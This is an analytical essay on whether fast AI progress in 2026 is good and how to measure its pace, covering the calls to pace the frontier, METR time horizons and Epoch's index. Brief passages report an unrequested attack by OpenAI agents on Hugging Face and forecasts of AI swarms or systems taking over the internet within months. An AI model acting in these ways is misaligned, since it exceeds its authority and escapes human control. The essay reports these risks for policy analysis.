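# Is fast AI progress good for us now, and how to tell when it becomes too fast

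## What the question asks and who disagrees about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have gained abilities very quickly in the 2020s. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models went in only four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. A few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable systems, known as the frontier. In 2026 many of the people building these systems began to argue publicly that the frontier might soon move too fast. Others, including the US president, rejected any slowdown.

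### Three questions in one

People who ask whether fast AI progress is good may be asking any of three questions. The first is whether AI has done more good than harm so far. The second is whether the next gain in capability would do more good than harm, regardless of what came before it. The third is whether, if that gain is coming anyway, it would be better for it to come faster or slower.

The answers can differ. Suppose someone took up running a year ago and now covers 30 kilometres a week. Running has made her healthier, so the total is good. Running 40 kilometres would make her healthier still, so the margin is good too. But she will probably hurt a tendon if she adds all ten kilometres next week, and probably won't if she spreads the increase over two months. At 120 kilometres a week, the total might still be good even though adding ten more would harm her, however gradually she did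 it. Increasing slowly could also leave her less prepared if she has a race in six weeks.

The same goes for AI. A disease that AI helped to cure counts towards AI's total benefit, but it has little bearing on whether next year's models should arrive next year or the year after. Somebody who thinks the next gain in capability would do harm however slowly it came wants a stop or a ceiling rather than a slower pace.

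### Level, increment, growth rate and acceleration

"Fast" is ambiguous too. Suppose we measure AI by the longest task that the best system can finish, in hours of skilled human work, and suppose the yearly readings are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 24. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Level (hours) | Increment (hours gained) | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
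| 3 | 8 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 200% |

The level is how much the systems can do at a given date. The increment is the amount added over the year, and the growth rate is that increment as a share of the level at the start of the year. Acceleration means a rise in the growth rate, so in this series it happens only in year 4. Year 3 counts here as steady exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of one year, although in ordinary speech people would say that progress accelerated then too, because the systems gained four hours instead of two.

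The difference matters because growth can become too much to handle even when its rate stays the same. If a country's courts, schools and security teams can absorb three hours' worth of new capability a year, they cope in year 2 and fall behind in year 3.

### The call to pace the frontier

The worry about acceleration comes mostly from the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI. At the end point, usually called recursive self-improvement, a system would design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached this point and that it is not inevitable. Philosophers have a related idea, the singularity hypothesis, which *Against the singularity hypothesis* breaks into components: some quantity such as intelligence, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a break in human history as the result. Someone can accept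 that growth will accelerate and still doubt that it will cause such a break.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up AI progress, and that capabilities might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

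That is a request for the option to slow down, without specifying when to use it. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, identify three claims implicit in the letter: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good way to deal with them. They consider the first claim uncertain because shortages of computing power or diminishing returns to research could keep growth at its current rate. They still favour preparing now, with policies that would have little downside if the risks turned out to be overblown.

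The signatories agree on less than the joint text suggests. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, commented that pacing works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to slow down what he calls a deadly race. Drake Thomas of Anthropic puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, though he calls this a loose impression that changes from day to day.

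Two months later, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He expects AI to bring enormous benefits, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, so his call to slow down does not come from pessimism about AI's overall effect.

He had not said this before because he thought the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense. He could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues what its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He now believes that if researchers had an extra year or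 two to spend on alignment before "critical levels of capability", they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

This argument depends on how capable AI systems are, because a month of delay allows more safety research when the systems are advanced enough to study. It seems right for alignment research. It is weaker as a judgment about delay in 2023, because Amodei also values delay for giving the public more time to deliberate, and that reason applied just as well then.

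Two things changed Amodei's mind. The first, a claim about acceleration, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This second concern is about AI's level of capability, and pace matters only because it determines how soon AI reaches that level. The six to twelve months are his own estimate, and he shows no calculation for it.

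His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and assess how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
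3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

By the end of November, Amodei had moved from a plan for companies towards one for legislators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on AI's use in building its successors. He still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he presents such voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The first step had also begun, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second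 Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies' evaluators lack the full employee-like access the companies promised.

OpenAI's position shifted more. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development. On 30 November he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow. They would cap the level of capability but allow any growth rate below the cap, although OpenAI also calls for developers to show adequate safeguards before they pass successive thresholds.

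### Who thinks the pace is too fast

Many who signed the July letter do not object to today's pace. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now heads Strategic Futures at OpenAI, wrote in August that he and most of the signatories he knew meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a round-up of the argument, along with Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine onto a car doing 65 miles an hour.

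Samuel Hammond gives the reasoning in the same round-up. He argues that human friction has until now left gaps between model releases, which researchers and the public used to test the new systems and adapt. He expects that once AI research runs without people, gains that used to take three to six months will arrive at least every 24 hours. He is concerned only about acceleration. Part of his evidence is thin, however. He fitted a straight line to release dates, got roughly one new frontier model a day by January 2027, and himself questioned whether such a schedule makes sense.

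"Faster than today's rate" is also ambiguous. Under steady exponential growth, next year's increment is larger than this year's, so progress will be faster in that sense even if the growth rate stays constant. Ball's remark leaves unclear whether he would accept only larger increments or also a higher growth rate. He does not regard the present situation as comfortable. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) describes an urgent effort to repair software flaws that AI systems have found, and he expects the next dangerous capability to bring its own emergency that overlaps with this one.

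In November it became harder to distinguish today's pace from a coming acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from inside the company and concluded that by October 2026 it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the speed-up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the finding with Amodei's own appeals.

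If METR is right, some acceleration has already happened. But the figure comes from points on Anthropic's internal capability index, and it shows a higher growth rate only if equal steps on that index represent equal proportional gains. Critics also objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster.

Ball discussed the METR study in a November post, *Iron Makes Iron*. He supports laws against handing the development of new AI to AI with little practical human oversight. Whether a company has crossed that line depends on who controls the research, so measuring the speed of AI progress would not settle it. He also fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement will lead to policies that treat every use of AI to improve AI as harmful, and to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine.

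Others think the pace is already too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warned in a BBC interview, cited in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, that without slowing from the current rate there was a strong chance of everyone dying in the immediate future. He objects to the growth rate, and so, fundamentally, does Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, whereas Amodei hopes that one or two years would achieve a great deal. Much of their disagreement is about how long alignment will take, and neither can point to a measurement of that.

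The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the calls for a pause in November. According to Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. That forecast relies on progress accelerating. Senator Bernie Sanders based his demand for a pause on the level of capabilities instead. In an August letter to three AI chief executives, he argued that capabilities had reached the critical threshold at which the companies had promised to stop. His argument would hold even if progress had become very slow. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, likewise thought the situation in August was dangerous enough that no one should be doing capabilities research at a frontier company.

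In August, Mowshowitz did not think a full pause was warranted. By November he was writing that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if companies built it in 2027, and that "we need more time". He also challenges Amodei's phrase "infeasible and undesirable", which combines two objections and leaves unclear whether Amodei would welcome a pause that every relevant country joined.

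### Who would not slow down

President Trump's objection is about rivalry with China. TechRadar reports that he said in September that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins". He is concerned with the gap between the two countries' levels, which a slowdown that both sides kept to would not change. His government later took some small steps, though none of them limits the pace. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #188*, the White House accord with the technology companies allowed the labs to agree on safety standards together and urged them to bring in embedded evaluators. Amodei also credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

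The Chinese government attacked the motive behind the September appeals, calling them "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global governance of AI. Amodei had given Beijing some reason for this response, since his essay describes a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger. In the United States, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that suit it. In response to this charge, UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's point that real regulatory capture is slow and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas this argument is public. Motives matter for judging who should write the rules, but the charge has no bearing on the level, the growth rate or the acceleration.

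Some of the opposition is based on a different forecast of AI progress. Mowshowitz thinks people who want AI to go "fast" imagine progress that is quick by historical standards but much slower than the signatories expect. By his account, most signatories also want AI to move at least as fast as these people imagine.

Some people think the danger is overstated. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark. He compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. Naam disputes both the level of AI's abilities and their growth rate. He makes little use of data from Anthropic,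 which he says has not released equally detailed figures, so his case and METR's mostly concern different companies.

Economists tend to be cautious for broader reasons. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *How fast is transformative AI approaching?*, describes an "Acela Corridor Consensus", named after the train line that joins Washington, New York and Boston. Its members, mostly at banks, government bodies and think tanks, regard generative AI as an important general-purpose technology but see no strong evidence of a historic break. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but they find that each further gain costs more research money than the last, which makes runaway acceleration in the future less likely.

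Noah Smith, an economics writer, summarises their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* and now doubts that this is the right debate. Introducing Fist and Khan's post on his blog, he wrote that there is a substantial chance AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses, and noted that it can already design viruses not found in nature. His fear is about the level of AI capability, so it would remain even if the growth rate never rose again.

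## Measuring the pace of progress

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Ramez Naam found that OpenAI's systems were improving only slowly at real work. They studied different companies, but they also used different measures. Depending on the measure, the same year of progress can look like steady growth, acceleration or hardly any change.

### How steady growth adds up

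Much of the argument about pace relies on the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in 2025. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it succeeds at 50% of the time.

Suppose the best model today has a time horizon of 1 hour, and the horizon doubles every 4 months. A year contains three doublings, so the horizon reaches 8 hours after one year and 64 hours after two. The growth rate is constant, since the horizon multiplies by eight each year, but the horizon gains 7 hours in the first year, 56 in the second, and 448 in the third.

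On a chart with an ordinary axis, this series looks flat at first and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, it is a straight line, and acceleration bends that line upwards.

The horizon after *m* months is the starting horizon times 2^(*m*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months. Because *d* is in the exponent, small differences in it soon produce large differences in the projected horizon. The four doubling times below are all estimates for METR's own series, published by METR and the press since 2025.

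| Doubling time | Growth over one year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 100 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 300 times |

### Why "exponential" depends on the scale

Comparing increments requires a scale with equal units, and calculating growth rates also requires a true zero. Celsius and Fahrenheit both have equal units, so we can say on either scale that the temperature rose as much today as it did yesterday. But the zero on both scales is arbitrary, so a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as a day at 10 degrees. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees.

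Hours may not have equal units and a true zero when they measure capability, as they do when they measure time. Going from 1-hour to 2-hour tasks might require a bigger improvement in a model than going from 63-hour to 64-hour tasks. If we count doublings instead of hours, the horizons of 1, 8 and 64 hours become 0, 3 and 6, and progress is linear, with the same increment every year.

People who call AI progress linear and people who call it exponential may agree about every fact. "Linear" is reasonable because performance tends to rise by a similar amount each time developers multiply their resources, while the resources grow exponentially. To decide which description is more useful, we have to relate the performance scale to something outside it, such as the value of the work a system can do or the damage it could cause.

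Some claims, such as those about when AI systems first passed a named level, don't depend on the scale. If a model first completed 8-hour tasks in March, that stays true whether we plot hours, doublings or any other score that keeps the models in the same order. In the example above, it took a year to get from 1 hour to 8 and another year to get from 8 to 64. To conclude that progress was steady, we must also assume that those two steps were equally large.

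### METR's time horizon

AI models quickly learn to get near-perfect scores on most tests, and their scores on harder replacements can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this leaves no consistent measure for plotting a long-term trend. METR got around the problem by measuring how long people take to complete tasks from several tests, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale.

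The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it can't get reliable timings it uses an expert's estimate, which it did for 29 percent of tasks in the version that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed. Each AI model then attempts each task several times. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time:

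log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(task length)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when a model succeeds half the time. A more capable model has a higher *a*. The slope *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the right-hand side equals zero. An 80 percent horizon can be used when more reliability is needed, and it is shorter. If *b* stays the same from model to model, both horizons grow at the same rate.

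A model with a 2-hour horizon may reliably complete some 2-hour tasks and consistently fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

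| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours | |

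The first four rows come from a table METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have accelerated since 2024. Later that year, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster pace at a doubling every four months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

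These periods overlap, so the three figures describe one series that gets steeper towards the end. They also rest on few models. The trend since 2023 uses 11 models that were the most capable when they came out, and the trend since 2024 uses fewer. METR kept its earlier estimates for the oldest models (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) because it could not easily retest them.

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days with its old tasks and 89 days with the new ones, although it also used a slightly different set of models. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as GPT-4's with the old tasks and 91 times as long with the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

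Nguyen and Fithian found a problem with the scale. They used the results of 26 AI models to estimate how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI, and compared this with how long the task took people. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. They conclude that progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, even though both are tenfold increases.

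Frontier models crossed this easy stretch at about the time the trend seemed to accelerate. METR put GPT-4o, from May 2024, at 6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at an hour. Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results counts against the easy stretch as the explanation for the acceleration. They also scored each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after they rescaled those scores to fit METR's axis, the points were almost identical to METR's. The shape of METR's chart therefore seems roughly right as a record of ability, even if some of the times are wrong.

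By early 2026, the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. METR can find the limit of a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the Opus 4.6 result was. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

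METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Its task collection now includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than its earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

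A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than January's 89 days and slightly shorter than the four-month doubling time of 2025. Neither difference means much, because changing the tasks shifted the estimate by 20 days in January. METR's series is good evidence that growth was faster from 2024 onwards than before, but it doesn't show that growth accelerated again in 2026.

The November tasks also have not been tested for Nguyen and Fithian's main concern, which is that longer tasks may not follow the pattern of shorter ones. They warn that there could be another flat stretch, or a steep one, beyond 30 hours.

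The writer Nathan Witkin rejects the measure altogether in *Against the METR graph*. He objects that METR relied on a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic because a computer can mark them, they involve no other agents, and mistakes have minor consequences. METR acknowledges that AI does worse on messier work. The unrealistic tasks are a strong reason not to read the horizon as the length of any job that AI could do, but a weaker reason to doubt the growth rate. If the horizon for messy work is always a tenth of the horizon for METR's tasks, both have the same doubling time.

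METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different levels. But the method depends on tasks being harder for AI when they take people longer, which isn't always the case. For questions about videos, METR found only a weak relationship between the two.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together, based on which students answered which questions correctly. Two students who sat different exams can be placed on the same scale if enough other students took both. In the same way, the ECI can compare GPT-4 with models that were given tests that didn't exist in 2023.

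The disadvantage is that a point on the index has no meaning outside it. The index's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, but that doesn't mean Astra is 11 percent more capable. The 17-point gain is meaningful only in comparison with other gains on the index.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 points a year. Like METR's series, these figures suggest one acceleration in 2024 and roughly steady progress afterwards.

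The two measures also give similar rates of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, which gives a doubling time of seven and a half months, close to METR's long-run figure. The agreement is partly built in, since the rule comes from the models in METR's own sample, but it shows that linear growth in the ECI and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

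Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index provide evidence of a further acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). If five points still correspond to one doubling, the doubling time has fallen by nearly half.

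This result depends on which models METR included. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. But outsiders can't test the unreleased models, so they have to take the most important data points on trust.

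Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two more reservations, both from METR. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal year look fast by comparison.

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with its competitors. That would explain how Anthropic could speed up while the frontier advanced at a steady rate. It can't be the whole explanation if Anthropic's unreleased models are now well ahead of everyone else's, but the public record doesn't settle whether they are. On present evidence, the public frontier has advanced steadily since 2024, and Anthropic has probably accelerated.

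### Revenue as a measure of use

Revenue avoids the trouble with scales because every dollar counts the same and zero means no revenue, so we can compare both increments and growth rates. But revenue measures how much people pay for AI, which depends on prices, sales staff and competition as well as on what the models can do. Revenue from successful new products also tends to grow exponentially at first, whatever the technology behind them.

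OpenAI's annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) slightly more than tripled, from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. In August 2026, The Business Times put it above $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. If the 2025 figure is for the end of that year, revenue was still roughly tripling annually, so its growth rate had not increased.

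Less than seven weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* gave a much higher figure, based on unnamed sources. If it is right, revenue was growing about fivefold a year, and growth was accelerating rather than steady. But a jump from $40 billion to $70 billion in seven weeks is so large that the two reports may not be measuring the same thing.

There is a better case for acceleration at Anthropic. Amodei said that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned for 10 times a year, as Clubic reported in *It surprised us*. This means they roughly tripled in three months, a pace that would multiply them by about 80 if it lasted a year. Even a real acceleration in revenue needn't mean that the models improved faster, because sales can rise sharply when a steadily improving product becomes good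 enough for a large group of customers.

### Progress on real research tasks

OpenAI has published data on how often its agents succeed at the tasks its own researchers give them. From this data, Naam estimated an 80 percent time horizon of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google, which published similar data, is about nine minutes. He calculates that converting the models' index scores into time horizons would have predicted nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his estimate.

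A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If each doubling takes four months, real work would be about 20 months behind the benchmark, on the same exponential curve. Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that someone who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast.

His more important claim is that the gap is widening. In September, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he read OpenAI's data up to July as flat. Now that the data runs to October, he describes slow growth.

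OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate on tasks that take a human two to four hours doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October, and that the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

METR's formula shows how both readings could be right. Put each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and draw one curve through OpenAI's two figures for March and another through the two for October. The 50 percent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, which is a doubling every five months. But the 80 percent horizon goes only from 13 minutes to 16. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones, so the curve got flatter. (This is only a sketch. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80 percent values lie far outside the range of the data.)

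Which horizon to use depends on how serious a failure would be. A researcher who can check an agent's work and run it again gains a lot from a 46 percent success rate, and so does a hacker who can keep trying. A company that wants an agent to run its payroll cares about the 80 percent horizon, or more likely the 99 percent one.

The mix of tasks also affects the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run the company's models. The average will understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if they hand over more monitoring. METR's fixed set of tasks doesn't have this problem, though its tasks are less like real work.

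### Usual errors

METR's figure of about 40 hours, a working week, is for 50 percent success, while Naam's 16 minutes is for 80 percent. Comparing them directly is the easiest mistake to make, and it makes benchmarks appear to exaggerate AI's abilities 150-fold. On Naam's conversion, the benchmark figure at 80 percent is nearly nine hours. The different success rates therefore account for a factor of between four and five, which leaves a factor of 33 worth debating.

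Another error is to use a saturated test to measure the pace of progress. When a model solves nearly everything, its score can't rise much further, so progress seems to stop even if the next model is far better. A saturated test can still set a minimum for a model's ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of how well models reason without writing out their steps. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score, so the testers could only place its horizon somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour. Even 8 minutes exceeded their earlier median forecast, which was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

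A test that every model fails doesn't show how fast models are improving, because a pass mark hides any improvement below it. One of METR's new tasks was to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed ones useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results are good evidence about the present level of AI in work that takes judgment, but they don't show whether models are approaching the standard quickly or slowly.

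OpenAI has proposed a measure of pace that doesn't depend on a set of tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other developers to do the same. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better, and the minimum is 1. Perplexity can show improvements too small to change any test result. But a fall in perplexity doesn't by itself show what new things a model can do, and a fall from 10 to 9 may not represent as much progress as a fall from 5 to 4.

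Finally, people fit trends to too few models. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Taken alone, those two points give a doubling time of two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee could not tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written in March, she considered this much too conservative. METR reported about 40 hours in November, which would match the top of the range she had thought likely, though METR measured it with different tasks.

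*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of the companies' computing power. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. The latest reported figure is the same, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

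## Counting the benefits of AI so far

Longer time horizons and higher index scores are not benefits in themselves. To show that AI has done some good, we need to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, and measure how much the difference is worth to people. Many popular statistics include neither the comparison nor the measurement. For example, Google's chief executive reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. We can't tell from this how much code the engineers would have written without AI, or whether any extra code has made people better off.

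### What people would need to be paid to give AI up

Sales are a poor guide to AI's value because most users pay nothing. Economists prefer consumer surplus, which is the most a person would pay for something minus its price. Someone who would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 has a monthly surplus of $10.

When people already use a service, researchers usually ask how much users would have to be paid to give it up, rather than how much they would pay for it. A subscriber who quits also saves the fee, so the answer is already net of the price.

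The newest estimate comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which puts the surplus of US users at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 users one question: would you give up all AI tools for a month, starting tomorrow morning, for this sum of money? They picked the sum at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gave them a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value:

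$124.50 a month × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The median was only about $11, so half of all users would have given up AI for a month for that much or less. If everyone valued it at the median, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. But 12 percent of respondents turned down even $500. Counted at $500 each, they would make up about $60 of the $124.50 average. Most of the surplus therefore goes to a minority who rely on AI heavily.

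That was even truer in 2024. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that year's surplus at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Yet in a small survey from December 2024, the median user would have given up AI for 52 cents.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list several weaknesses. The choice was hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may like digital tools more than most people do. The $500 limit lowers the estimate, and the one-month period may too, since a year without AI could be more than twelve times as bad as a month. The method also leaves out effects on other people and longer-term effects such as lost expertise.

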